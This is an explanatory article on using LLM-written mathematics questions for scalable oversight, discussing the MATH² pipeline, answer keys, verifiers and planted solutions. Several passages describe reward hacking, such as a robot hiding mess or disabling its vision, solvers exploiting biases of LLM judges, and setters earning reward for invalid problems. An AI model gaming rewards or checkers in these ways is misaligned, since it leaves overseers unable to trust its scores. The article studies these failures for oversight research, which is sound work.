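# LLM-generated questions as a tool for scalable oversight in structured reasoning

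## What is proposed, and what a question needs to be useful for oversight

Large language models (LLMs) can write new problems as well as answer them. This is most useful in structured reasoning domains such as mathematics, code, logic and optimisation, where problems have definite answers and people or programs can check the steps. In 2024 a group of researchers suggested that model-written questions might contribute to scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems reliably even where they outperform the people or models that supervise them. Most of the evidence on such questions is about using them to build harder tests and train better models, and few studies test oversight directly.

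### Supervising work that one cannot judge

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described scalable oversight as the problem of training a system when judging its work properly takes too long to do every time. Their example is a robot that cleans an office. Its designers roughly want an office that a user would be happy with after inspecting it for a few hours. They can't inspect that thoroughly for every training example, so they rely on quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot rewarded for an office without visible mess can cover the mess up or disable its own vision. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Amodei and colleagues mainly suggested giving the robot its true reward, based on the full judgement, on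 only a small share of its attempts, perhaps letting it choose which ones. The robot would then learn which of the quicker signals predict that reward.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) considers cases where nobody on the supervising side can give the right verdict, unlike in the office, where somebody still can at some expense. It defines the problem as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task" and counts labels, reward signals and critiques as supervision.

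In their example, a group of people without clinical training wants a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, and they may not consult a clinician or the medical literature. The model has learned from more medical research than any one clinician has, but also from outdated and debunked research and a lot of uninformed social media posts. The group is the overseer, meaning the person, model or combination of both that does the supervising, and it cannot directly tell which of these sources an answer draws on. It could accept only answers that the model gives consistently and backs with reasonable-sounding evidence. Bowman and colleagues warn that this may fail. A model that has learned a popular falsehood, for example, can repeat it consistently.

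Looking things up does not necessarily help either. In an experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025), people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

It is also hard to confirm that an oversight method has worked, because humans by definition struggle to evaluate the tasks that call for scalable oversight (*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, 2024). Structured domains look attractive here because the author of a mathematics problem can sometimes know the answer for certain, even though most people and most models could not find it.

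### The 2024 proposal

Shah, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions*, had strong LLMs write mathematics questions that each combine two skills, which people corrected and made harder. One short paragraph of their introduction concerns scalable oversight, a notion they take from Bowman and colleagues. They acknowledge that people usually discuss it in the context of alignment and safety. They then ask how human experts can reliably evaluate a model's understanding of high-school or first-year university mathematics when the model has already trained on all the available exams and textbooks, and whether people and AI systems could together produce more novel evaluations.

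This problem differs from that of the people without clinical training. A mathematician can mark a high-school exam but lacks one that the model has not already seen.

The abstract of *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* suggests that the method may carry over to other fields that depend on structured reasoning, and might serve "as a component of scalable oversight". Shah and colleagues posted four versions between July 2024 and February 2025, and the sentence is still in the abstract listed with the fourth, as well as the one on the site of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Their project page, *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Questions*, explains this as human experts using AI assistance to evaluate highly capable models. The paper's closing section looks forward to producing high-quality data in "domains beyond mathematics" but does not mention oversight.

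In these passages, Shah and colleagues propose a link between the questions and scalable oversight, but they do not test it. They never had an overseer use the questions to supervise a model that knew more than the overseer did. The people in their pipeline knew enough mathematics to supply the final answers themselves.

It makes a good case that human-written tests become less useful for measuring models over time. Shah and colleagues report that training on a million synthetic examples raised Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to roughly the level of GPT-4 on MATH, then a standard set of mathematics problems. When other researchers wrote a new version of GSM8K, another standard set, many models scored lower on it than on the original. Leading models also did significantly worse on recent editions of the Chinese university entrance exam than on older ones.

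Some of the rise in scores is real improvement, which calls for harder questions. Some also comes from training aimed at a particular test, and new questions would help with that even if they were no harder than the old ones. A model that writes questions could in principle provide both kinds of question, and its operator can run it again once a published set has leaked into training data.

### Testing a model and training it

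Generated questions have two uses, testing and training. In testing, an overseer scores a model's answers to infer what the model can do, without changing it. In training, the scores are used to change the model. In both cases, the setter is the model that writes the questions, the solver is the model that answers them, and the answer key is the answer treated as correct in scoring.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces to two projects of 2024, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. *ReSyn* (2026) sets out the steps. The solver receives a question and produces several candidate answers $a_1, \ldots, a_G$. A checker $V$, which is whatever decides whether an answer is correct, gives each one a score $r_i = V(a_i)$ of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then makes the answers that scored 1 more likely and those that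 scored 0 less likely, and moves on to another question. The same scores yield the pass rate, the share of a solver's sampled answers to a question that are scored correct:

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i$$

If six of eight sampled answers are right, the pass rate is 0.75.

Many checkers are ordinary programs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists exact answer checkers, compilers, unit tests (small programs that run a piece of code and inspect its output) and proof checkers. These programs take little compute and return the same result every time, but they can be brittle. *VerifyBench* (2025) notes that a checker that compares the final answer with a reference may reject a correct answer written in an unusual form.

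A model judge, an LLM that reads the response and decides whether it is correct, handles variation in wording better. Shah and colleagues used one, GPT-4 Omni, to compare each response with the reference solution. But a solver could exploit the judge's biases. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites earlier findings that LLM judges favour answers based on their position, their length or whether the judge itself generated them.

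### Four requirements

For a generated question to help an overseer, it should meet four requirements:

1. It is well posed: clear, consistent and complete enough to have the definite answer it asks for.
2. Its answer key is correct.
3. It is hard for the solver in question.
4. Success on it says something about the work that the overseer wants to supervise.

For example, one question that an LLM wrote for Shah and colleagues was to find the smallest positive integer $k$ such that 9 and 10 both divide $k^3 - k$ and the digits of $k$ add up to a prime.

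The question is well posed, since if any such numbers exist then one of them is the smallest. Many generated questions are not. Shah and colleagues report trigonometry questions that leave out a necessary angle or distance, and geometry problems that describe impossible figures. A validator is whatever decides if a question is sound before any answer is scored. Its job is different from a checker's, and a pipeline can have an excellent checker but no validator.

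The correct answer to the example is 89. Since $k^3 - k = (k-1)k(k+1)$ is a product of three consecutive numbers, only one of them is a multiple of 3, and that one must be a multiple of 9 for the product to be a multiple of 90. So $k$ leaves remainder 0, 1 or 8 on division by 9. The digit sum of $k$ leaves the same remainder as $k$, and the smallest prime with one of these remainders is 17. The smallest number with digit sum 17 is 89, and $88 \times 89 \times 90$ is a multiple of 90. An overseer who cannot follow this argument can still find the answer with a short program that tries 1, 2, 3 and so on until both conditions hold, but many questions have no such shortcut.

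Wrong keys do more harm than just adding noise. Suppose a tenth of the keys in a set are wrong because the setter made mistakes. A solver that answers every question correctly scores 90%, while one that repeats the setter's mistakes but is otherwise correct scores 100%, so training on these keys pushes the first solver towards the second's answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the only failure mode of verifiable rewards as answers that pass the check without really being correct, for instance by exploiting weak tests of code. This assumes that the question and the key are trustworthy, but neither is a safe assumption when a model has written both.

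Difficulty depends on the solver and its tools. A solver that can run code finds 89 as easily as the overseer does. Shah and colleagues complain that models often confuse difficulty with tedious calculation, which is easy for a solver with a calculator. Pass rate is the natural measure of difficulty, and its extreme values are the least informative. A question that every candidate model passes cannot rank them. In training, a question whose sampled answers all get the same score offers no contrast between good and bad attempts.

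But a low pass rate can also mean that the question is broken. Suppose a setter writes 100 questions, of which ten are faulty and another ten are sound but too hard for the solver, and the solver scores zero on all twenty. If an overseer keeps only the questions with a pass rate of zero, the share of faulty questions rises from a tenth to half. The problem is worse if the setter is being trained and is rewarded when the solver fails. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calls the result "spurious difficulty", since without a validity check the setter can collect reward for invalid or underspecified problems. The paper's remedy is to count the solver's failures only after a verifier has accepted the problem and its reference answer.

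Of these requirements, relevance to the supervised work gets the least attention. A solver that answers 89 has apparently handled divisibility and digit sums together at least once, though it could have guessed, and a checker that looks only at the final answer would pass a lucky guess. The people in the medical example learn almost nothing from that answer about whether to trust the model's advice.

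In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an organiser looks for conflicts in a conference schedule by checking one of its $J$ requirements, chosen at random. If there is a conflict, the check exposes it with probability at least $1/J$, whatever the LLM says in the schedule's defence. The organiser therefore knows how strongly a passed check supports this particular schedule. By contrast, a score on generated mathematics questions gives no comparable figure for work outside the test, so somebody has to find out by experiment how the score relates to that work.

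### Why more training data is not yet oversight

A solver could become much better at competition mathematics by training on sound, difficult generated questions with correct keys, but it is less clear that this would help the overseer. A program could already check answers to these questions before the training. On answers that no program can check, the overseer would face a stronger model with the same means of judging it as before. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that verifiable rewards are limited to verifiable tasks, and that open-ended helpfulness mostly is not one.

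Some critics object to the whole field on similar grounds. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes the argument that scalable oversight is generic late-stage capabilities work, since getting superhuman systems to do what people want covers almost everything a developer would want anyway. The paper includes this in a list of intuitive arguments for and against the field, all of which it labels dubious. The argument is too sweeping, because a method can serve both safety and capabilities. Amodei and colleagues already expected their own remedy to be useful for reinforcement learning apart from safety. Bowman and colleagues count reward signals as supervision, so a setup that supplied correct rewards for problems its overseer could not have solved would achieve part of what scalable oversight aims to do.

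Using generated questions for oversight therefore requires evidence beyond training gains. For testing, the evidence must show that a solver's scores on the questions predict its errors in work the overseer cannot check. For training, it must show that the answer keys stay correct and the questions stay hard as the solver becomes more capable than whoever writes and checks them, and that the solver's improvement carries over to the work the overseer cannot check. Bowman and colleagues describe a way to measure such things with present models, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do and experts take part only at the end, to grade the outcome.

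## Building hard questions from pairs of skills

Shah and colleagues called their test set MATH² because they wanted each of its 210 questions to require two of the skills that MATH problems test one at a time.

### From a list of skills to a draft

*Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs* (Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to produce the list of skills. GPT-4 first named the one skill needed for each of the 7,500 training questions in MATH. This gave about 5,000 names, many too specific to reuse. For example, it labelled a question about the circle inscribed in a triangle "understanding of triangle properties and circle radius calculation". GPT-4 then grouped similar names into 117 broader skills and relabelled every question with one of these, which changed the triangle question's label to "understanding of triangles".

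The labels were useful for prompting. GPT-4 solved 53.9% of MATH test questions when its prompt contained solved examples of the same skill, and 50.3% when the examples came only from the same broad topic, such as algebra.

Shah and colleagues followed this procedure and got 114 skills. They dropped a few simple ones, such as basic arithmetic, and drew random pairs from the rest, with one skill from algebra or pre-algebra and the other from a different part of MATH. Three solved MATH questions illustrated each skill. An LLM then went through five steps:

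1. It judged whether the two skills were essentially the same. If they were, the pair was no use, because similar skills might lead to simpler questions.
2. It wrote a question that needs both skills, along with a brief solution. The prompt asked for a single final result, and for an exact answer unless the question allowed an approximate one. It also contained two sample conversations in which a person criticises a model's questions and the model improves them.
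3. It tried to solve the question while looking for flaws, and stopped if it found one. The prompt for this step left out the names of the skills and the solved examples, to avoid biasing the attempt.
4. It judged the question and the attempted solution against seven criteria. The question had to ask for one answer, have an exact answer, need both skills at about the difficulty of the solved examples, be clear and complete, avoid overly complex computation, describe a realistic and consistent situation, and be grammatical. The model voted four times and the majority decided.
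5. It solved the question again, four times, now with the solved examples in the prompt. The most frequent answer became the provisional answer key. If all four answers differed, the question was probably ambiguous and the pipeline discarded it.

The solution from the second step is not used again. Shah and colleagues found that models very often made up solutions in that step, even to questions that made no sense.

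LLMs write the questions, validate them and supply the answer key, so a mistake can survive all five steps. One of the paper's sample runs produced a question about the units digit of a product of fractions, which passed validation even though one of the model's solutions gave 6 and the other gave 0. The pipeline compares the four final answers with each other but has no rule for comparing them with the earlier attempt. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that none of the faults they list disappears completely, and conclude that people have to check the questions.

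### From the draft to the final question

Annotators checked that each question was valid and used both skills, and that the solution was correct. Shah and colleagues also encouraged them to make questions harder for automated tools but still easy for people.

One draft asked for the sum of the smallest and largest prime divisors of $15^4 + 16^4$. Models tend to compute this number, 116,161, and then factor it. It equals $17 \times 6833$, and both factors are prime, so the answer is 6,850. An annotator changed the question to ask for the sum of the two smallest prime divisors of $23^{17} + 17^{17}$, which has 24 digits.

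The new question has a short solution. Both powers are odd, so their sum is even and 2 is a divisor. For any odd exponent $n$, $a^n + b^n$ is a multiple of $a + b$, which here is 40, so 5 is a divisor too. The only prime between 2 and 5 is 3. Both powers leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, so their sum leaves remainder 1 and 3 is not a divisor. The answer is $2 + 5 = 7$.

A person who knows the fact about odd exponents hardly has to calculate, while a model that multiplies everything out in text will probably make a mistake somewhere. But a few lines of code can still find the answer immediately. The revision also made the draft's answer useless, so the annotator had to supply a new one.

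According to the latest version of the paper, annotators changed the question, the solution or both in 130 of the 210 pairs (61.9%). They changed 59 questions and 97 solutions, so in 71 pairs they changed only the solution. Some of those changes just made the solution clearer, so annotators found at most 71 wrong answer keys among the questions they left unchanged. An earlier version reports 64 changed questions. Three of the changes improved the wording, 22 were small but altered the answer, and 39 were substantial, either correcting the question or making it harder or less tedious.

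These counts understate the human work because they leave out the drafts that annotators read and rejected. Shah and colleagues do not report how long that review took, so it cannot be compared with the time an expert would need to write such questions from scratch.

### Why the new score is close to the square of the old one

GPT-4o answered 60.3% of MATH² correctly, compared with 77.5% of MATH. According to the project page, *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Questions*, the 25 models tested scored consistently lower on MATH² than on MATH. Newer models have since replaced these, so the scores are mainly useful for studying the questions.

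If $X$ is a model's score on MATH and $Y$ its score on MATH², then $Y$ is roughly $X^2$. For GPT-4o, $0.775^2 = 0.601$, which is almost exactly its actual score. Shah and colleagues offer an explanation that they call heuristic. Suppose that there are $N$ skills and that a model applies skill $i$ correctly with probability $s_i$. If a MATH question needs one skill, the model's score on MATH is the average of these probabilities. If a MATH² question needs skills $i$ and $j$, and the model's success with one does not depend on its success with the other, it solves the question with probability $s_i s_j$. Averaging over random pairs gives

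$$X = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} s_i, \qquad Y = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} s_i s_j = X^2.$$

One skill in each pair always came from algebra or pre-algebra, where models do well, so the pairs were not completely random. This seems to matter little. In the experiments of Didolkar and colleagues, GPT-4's scores by subject average about 74% for those two subjects and 42% for the other five. Multiplying these averages gives 31%, close to the 29% from squaring its overall score.

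An earlier version of the paper has scores for 20 models, and the table below lists the six that did best on MATH. GPT-4o's MATH² score is four points higher in that version than in the latest one, which shows how much scores on such a small set can vary.

| Model | Questions it drafted | MATH | Square of MATH score | MATH² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 77.2% | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 73.5% | 54.1% | 46.2% |
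| GPT-4 Turbo | 116 | 73.3% | 53.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40 | 67.7% | 45.8% | 39.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 67.4% | 45.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 51 | 61.2% | 37.5% | 37.1% |

GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are useful to compare because their MATH scores are nearly equal. Squaring each model's MATH score gives a figure within a point of GPT-4 Turbo's result on the 210 questions, but almost eight points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. A score near 50% on that many questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than twice the standard error. With 20 models, one gap of that size could still be due to chance.

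Shah and colleagues conclude that a model's drop is predictable from its MATH score alone, regardless of its training. The project page lists four models that depart noticeably from this pattern, and three of them (o1-preview and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1) were trained to write out long chains of reasoning. The pattern may therefore depend on training.

They also take the square as a sign that the questions require a nontrivial combination of two distinct skills, but the same result can arise without any combining. If each item were a pair of randomly chosen MATH questions, with credit only when both answers are right, a model that solves a share $X$ of MATH would score about $X^2$. MATH² questions made of two separate parts, one after the other, would therefore fit the pattern as well as questions in which the skills interact.

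The expert annotators' choice of questions could also have lowered the scores. Shah and colleagues write that the annotators often picked questions that the LLMs had answered incorrectly. If this had a large effect, the models that drafted the questions should fall further short of the square than the others do. GPT-4 Turbo, which drafted over half of the set, doesn't show this larger shortfall, but Gemini 1.5 Pro does, so the table is inconclusive.

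The project page has better evidence on the rewriting. It reports that models did worse on the questions that people had modified than on those taken directly from the pipeline. The modified ones were even harder than Level 5 of MATH, its most difficult level. If a model scores exactly $X^2$ overall but lower on the modified questions, it must score above $X^2$ on the unmodified ones. The pipeline made those from pairs of skills without further help, and they are easier than the explanation implies. The close fit of the whole set is therefore partly a coincidence, which depends on how many questions the annotators modified and how hard those were.

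It is less clear that the rewriting itself caused the difference. Annotators may have preferred to work on questions that were already hard for models. Scoring the same models on each draft and its revision would separate the two effects, at least for drafts that were sound.

Shah and colleagues suggest that questions combining $k$ skills might produce scores near $X^k$, where $X$ is a model's score on single-skill questions. This would magnify the differences between models, but the effect would be limited for strong solvers. A solver that gets 90% of single-skill questions right would score 81% on pairs and 73% on triples. One that gets 99% right would still score 98% on pairs, and questions would have to combine 69 skills to lower its score to 50%. For a solver that has mastered every skill on the list, an overseer would need another way to make questions hard.

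### The questions as worked examples

Shah and colleagues also tested the quality of MATH² by using its questions as worked examples. They put up to four solved examples in a model's prompt before a MATH question, and compared three sources of examples. One baseline used four fixed examples from an existing evaluation suite. The other, which Didolkar and colleagues developed, used examples from the MATH training set that matched the skill of the question. Shah and colleagues' method matched skills in the same way but took the examples from MATH². Since MATH² does not cover every skill, they removed 913 test questions that needed a missing skill.

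Llama 3.1 70B gained the most. In an earlier version of the paper, it scored 57.8% with skill-matched examples from MATH and 65.6% with examples from MATH². GPT-4o rose only from 78.3% to 78.7%, and GPT-4 Turbo from 72.8% to 73.0%. The paper's conclusion still presents GPT-4o's result as evidence that the new questions are better examples than those in MATH.

Llama's gain also looks smaller next to its score without any examples, which was 67.4% on the full MATH test. The comparison is rough, because the two test sets differ by the 913 removed questions, but it suggests that the ordinary examples had lowered Llama's score and that the MATH² examples mostly reversed that drop.

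A good worked example needs a correct solution relevant to the question at hand. The test therefore gives some support to the corrected solutions in MATH², especially for the weaker models. It has little bearing on whether an overseer can learn anything about a solver's other work from its score on these questions.

### What is scalable about it

In everyday use, a method is scalable if it produces more without a matching increase in human effort, and MATH² may be scalable in this sense. Shah and colleagues say that the process made the annotators more productive, and that the models' incorrect solutions usually contained enough correct ideas for a person to complete them quickly. But they also describe the costs as moderately high, because the process uses commercial models heavily and requires a lot of human checking.

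They hope to reduce the checking with automated validation tools, for instance by having a model write its solution as code or in a formal language that a program can verify. Other researchers have tried to automate making questions harder. *SAND-Math*, by Manem, Brahma and colleagues, describes a pipeline that creates training problems and then makes them more complex in a stage called "Difficulty Hiking". This kind of automation could take over part of the annotators' job, though someone or something would still have to establish the answers to the harder problems.

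Checking the answers is also the obstacle to scalable oversight. The annotators of MATH² could correct a model's solution, but an overseer who knew less than the model would have had to accept the solution with any errors it contained.

The way the annotators worked suggests an experiment. If people can turn a model's failed attempt into a correct solution that they would not have found alone, the model has extended what they can supervise. Shah and colleagues did not measure this. A study could give the same draft questions to two groups of annotators, show only one group the models' attempts, and have experts who know the answers compare how many each group gets right.

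## How an overseer can know the answer to a question it could not solve

The annotators of MATH² started with a question and had to find or correct its answer, so they could only provide answer keys for problems they could solve. A question writer can also start with an answer and build a question around it. In some fields this is much easier than answering the finished question, which is the main reason to expect that an overseer could grade work it could not do itself.

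### An integral built from its answer

Differentiating a function means finding its rate of change, and anyone who knows a few fixed rules can do it. Integration goes the other way, from the rate of change back to the function. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) point out that differentiation is always possible and extremely fast, even for very large expressions. But the Risch algorithm, a general procedure for integration, takes more than 100 pages to describe completely. For some short functions, such as $e^{x^2}$, no formula made of the usual functions gives the integral.

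Suppose a setter chooses this function, for positive $x$:

$$F(x) = -\frac{\sin(\ln x)}{x}$$

The rule for differentiating a quotient gives

$$F'(x) = -\frac{\cos(\ln x)\cdot\frac{1}{x}\cdot x - \sin(\ln x)}{x^2} = \frac{\sin(\ln x) - \cos(\ln x)}{x^2}.$$

The setter shows the solver only the last expression and asks for its integral. The answer key is $F(x) + C$, where $C$ is any constant. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* includes a version of this question that a model derived from the simpler function $-1/x$.

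The solver has to find the way back. One route is to substitute $u = \ln x$, which turns the problem into

$$\int e^{-u}(\sin u - \cos u)\,du.$$

Integrating the sine term by parts gives $-e^{-u}\sin u + \int e^{-u}\cos u\,du$, and the leftover integral cancels the cosine term. This leaves $-e^{-u}\sin u$, which is $-\sin(\ln x)/x$ in the original variable. The setter did not have to find the substitution or notice the cancellation.

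A computer algebra system, a program that manipulates formulas exactly, can confirm the key by differentiating it and comparing the result with the question. It can check the solver's answer the same way, so the overseer does not strictly need the key for marking. Building the question from $F$ is still useful because it guarantees that an answer exists. If the setter instead wrote down a complicated function at random and the solver failed to integrate it, the overseer could not tell whether the question was hard or impossible.

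The check can fail when two formulas are equal but the program does not detect it. This seems to be rare, and *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* describes symbolic checks as nearly 100% reliable.

A key made this way is correct, but it may not be the only correct answer. If a setter picks 3 and asks for a number whose square is 9, $-3$ is also correct. The setter must either prove that its answer is unique or, as with integrals, use a checker that accepts every correct answer.

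### Other sources of a key

Many questions do not suit this method. The alternatives differ in how far an overseer can trust the key to a question it could not solve, and running a program comes closest to building the question from its answer. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a model write a short program and an input, then ran the program on that input to get the key. If the question is what the program returns, the key is correct as long as the program gives the same result every time.

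The guarantee is weaker when the question is in English and someone has to translate it into a program, because the translation can be wrong. For example, 89 is the answer to the earlier question about the smallest $k$ for which 9 and 10 divide $k^3 - k$ and the digits of $k$ add up to a prime. If the programmer mistakenly counted 1 as a prime, the search would stop at $k = 1$, since 9 and 10 divide $1^3 - 1 = 0$. The program would run without error and return 1 as the key.

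A proof assistant checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If it accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from its assumptions, no matter who found the proof or how hard it was to find. An overseer can therefore rely on a proof that it could not follow. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (Singla, Pareek and colleagues, 2026) mentions STP, a system in which a model writes conjectures and a formal verifier checks every proof of them. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means the same as the original question. For instance, if the assumptions accidentally contradict each other, any conclusion is provable. If nobody finds a proof, the overseer has no verified answer.

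Optimisation solvers give a similar guarantee for problems such as choosing which warehouses to open so that every customer is served at the lowest cost. The solver tracks the cheapest plan found so far and a lower bound on the cost of any plan. When the two are equal, the solver has proved that the plan is optimal. Singla and colleagues trained language models to write such problems and rewarded the models when the solver SCIP needed a long search. On warehouse problems written by the larger of their two main models, the median search was between 1.7 and 5 times as long after training as before.

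An overseer that gets the answer by running a program needs the program to solve the problem, a limitation that building the question from a known answer avoids. Singla and colleagues stopped the SCIP solver after 50,000 search nodes, and a problem that reaches such a cap may be left without a proven optimum. Running a program is most useful for overseeing a solver that is worse at optimisation than the program, such as a language model working without tools.

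An overseer can also have information that the solver lacks. If a setter writes a question from a document that the solver cannot see, such as the report of an unpublished experiment, the setter can find the answer in the document. The setter does not need to be more capable than the solver, but the answer key may be wrong if the document contains errors or the setter misreads it. The solver may also have seen the document in training. And a question that nobody could answer without the document tests access to information more than reasoning.

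### Votes, judges and experts

The remaining sources all depend on someone being able to answer the question, or at least recognise a right answer. A majority-vote key is the most frequent answer among many sampled from a model. This works well when the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. A model that is right in only 30% of its samples still produces the right key if its errors are varied enough that no wrong answer reaches 30%.

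A majority vote gives the wrong answer when the model makes the same mistake in most samples. Suppose that samples are independent and each gives one of only two answers. Each sample has a 60% chance of being right on an "ordinary" question and a 40% chance on a "trap" question. The table gives the chance that the majority is right for each type, and the share of correct answer keys in a set where 80% of the questions are ordinary and 20% are traps.

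| Votes per question | Ordinary question | Trap question | Correct keys in the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 56% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 61% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 79% |

More votes make the answer keys more accurate for ordinary questions but less accurate for trap questions. The share of correct keys in the whole set approaches but never exceeds 80%. Discarding questions on which the samples disagree does not help either, because the winning answer gets about 60% of the votes on both kinds of question. Polling several models helps only if they make different mistakes.

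A vote also cannot return an answer that none of the samples contained, so it cannot supply a correct key for a question the model never answers correctly. Singla and colleagues observe that the majority-vote labels in R-Zero, a system in which one model writes questions for another, become less reliable as the questions get harder. This is a serious problem for oversight because overseers most need reliable keys for hard questions.

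A model judge can do better than a vote if it has something to check, such as a worked solution or the steps the setter took to write the question. It can be used in fields where no program can check the answer, but it can overlook an error it would have made itself. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* used DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 to judge general mathematics questions for a model with four billion parameters. The judges were presumably much stronger than the model being trained, so the experiment does not show how well a judge works when the solver is stronger than the judge.

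Human experts are the best source of answers to many ordinary questions, as the corrections to MATH² suggest. They come last here because they can guarantee their solutions only for questions within their ability, and scalable oversight concerns questions beyond it. An expert can still help with those by building a question from its answer or by checking that a formal statement means what it should.

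### How to hide a planted solution

Researchers in computer science and physics have long built problems around known solutions, which they call planted solutions. Much of this work concerns satisfiability problems, which consist of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The solver must find values that meet every condition. To plant a solution, the setter picks values at random and then adds only conditions that these values meet.

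The simplest way to plant a solution reveals information about it. The planted values make each part of a three-part condition true or false, which gives eight possible patterns, and the setter excludes only the one in which all three parts are false. The other seven patterns contain 21 parts, of which 12 are true. If the setter picks evenly among these seven, a variable appears with its planted value in 4/7 of its occurrences, or about 57%. When there are many conditions, a solver can recover much of the solution by counting which value appears more often for each variable. According to *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (2026), planted problems are typically easy for methods that start from a guess and improve it step by step.

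Krzakala and Zdeborová described a remedy called quiet planting in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2009). Their main example is colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. According to *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT* (2012), planting is quiet when any property that holds for almost all random problems of a given kind also holds for almost all planted ones, and vice versa. The typical properties of a planted problem therefore don't reveal that somebody started from the answer. Planted problems are then about as hard as random ones, so they are easy if random ones are easy.

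*Generating Hard Ising Instances With Planted Solutions Using Post-Quantum Cryptographic Protocols* (2023) warns that properties such as hardness hold only for typical cases and as the number of variables grows without limit, which makes quiet planting less useful for small and medium-sized tests.

Hiding the solution from one method may also leave it exposed to another. Suppose the setter allows only conditions in which an odd number of the three parts is true. Three patterns have one true part and one pattern has three, so six of the twelve parts are true and counting reveals nothing. But each condition is now a linear equation about whether a sum is odd or even. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (2013) ranks these odd-or-even problems highest among planted problems for how well they hide their solution, yet Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook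 method for systems of linear equations, solves them.

Other constructions let the setter adjust the difficulty. *The Wishart planted ensemble* (2019) does this for optimisation problems with yes-or-no variables. According to *Generating Hard Ising Instances With Planted Solutions Using Post-Quantum Cryptographic Protocols*, these problems go from easy to hard and back to easy as the setter raises one ratio. The paper adds that nobody can determine the number of solutions without trying every possibility, so a checker should not require the planted one.

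In theory, a setter also needs a one-way function, a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, to make problems that are hard for every efficient solver while knowing the answers. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) explains this with a story about Professor Grouse, a teacher who wants to embarrass the young Gauss in class with a problem that Grouse can solve but Gauss cannot. Grouse picks a number $x$, computes $y = f(x)$ with a one-way function $f$, and asks Gauss for any $x'$ with $f(x') = y$.

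To quickly make problems that it can answer but a solver can't, an overseer needs a one-way function, which is quick to compute but hard to reverse. Any quick procedure for making problems with answers turns random choices into a problem and its answer. If the solver could reverse every quick procedure, it could work out the random choices from the problem, repeat the procedure and read off the answer. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, although modern cryptography assumes they do.

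A setter can sometimes know that an answer exists without knowing the answer. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes, for example, so a setter can pick a large number at random and ask for its prime factors. The checker can multiply the factors and test whether each is prime. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam show in *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* that if problems with easily checked answers can be hard on average, then one-way functions exist, or some hard problems belong to a type in which every problem has an answer, or both.

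An overseer needs less than Grouse does, since its questions only have to be hard for a particular solver. But finding suitable questions may take more work as the solver's ability grows. In one of the possible worlds that Impagliazzo describes, Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day to solve, and a year to find one that takes him more than a month.

### Whether backward questions resemble the real work

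The main objection to building questions from answers is that the questions may not be hard in the same way as the tasks an overseer wants to supervise. When Lample and Charton made integration questions backward, by differentiating random functions, the questions averaged 70 symbols and the answers 21. When they instead generated random functions and had software integrate them, the questions averaged 19 symbols and the answers 50. A solver could do well on the backward questions partly by learning to look for short answers.

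The backward method also misses some simple questions. The integral of $x^3 \sin x$ could appear in a textbook, but its answer, $-x^3\cos x + 3x^2\sin x + 6x\cos x - 6\sin x$, has 15 operators, and a setter is very unlikely to write exactly this by chance. *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions* (2024) gives an even simpler case, a complicated-looking expression that always equals 1, so its integral is $x$. Standard algebra software would detect this, but a model trained on generated integrals would probably have trouble with it because such questions hardly ever occur in its training data.

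A model trained on one kind of integral may do poorly on others. *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025) describes an earlier study in which models that predict integrals came close to perfect accuracy on test sets but had significant weaknesses on integrals unlike those in their training data. *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions* finds that existing methods of generating questions produce many similar ones, so test scores can also mislead because near-copies of training questions can end up in the test.

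Better generators can reduce the mismatch. Lample and Charton added a method based on integration by parts. It takes two random functions $F$ and $G$ with derivatives $f$ and $g$, and if the integral of $fG$ is already in the collection, it computes a new one:

$$\int Fg = FG - \int fG$$

This produces questions averaging about 18 symbols, close to the length of the forward ones, without integration software. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) instead builds questions from the steps of the Risch algorithm, with settings that control how long the questions and answers are.

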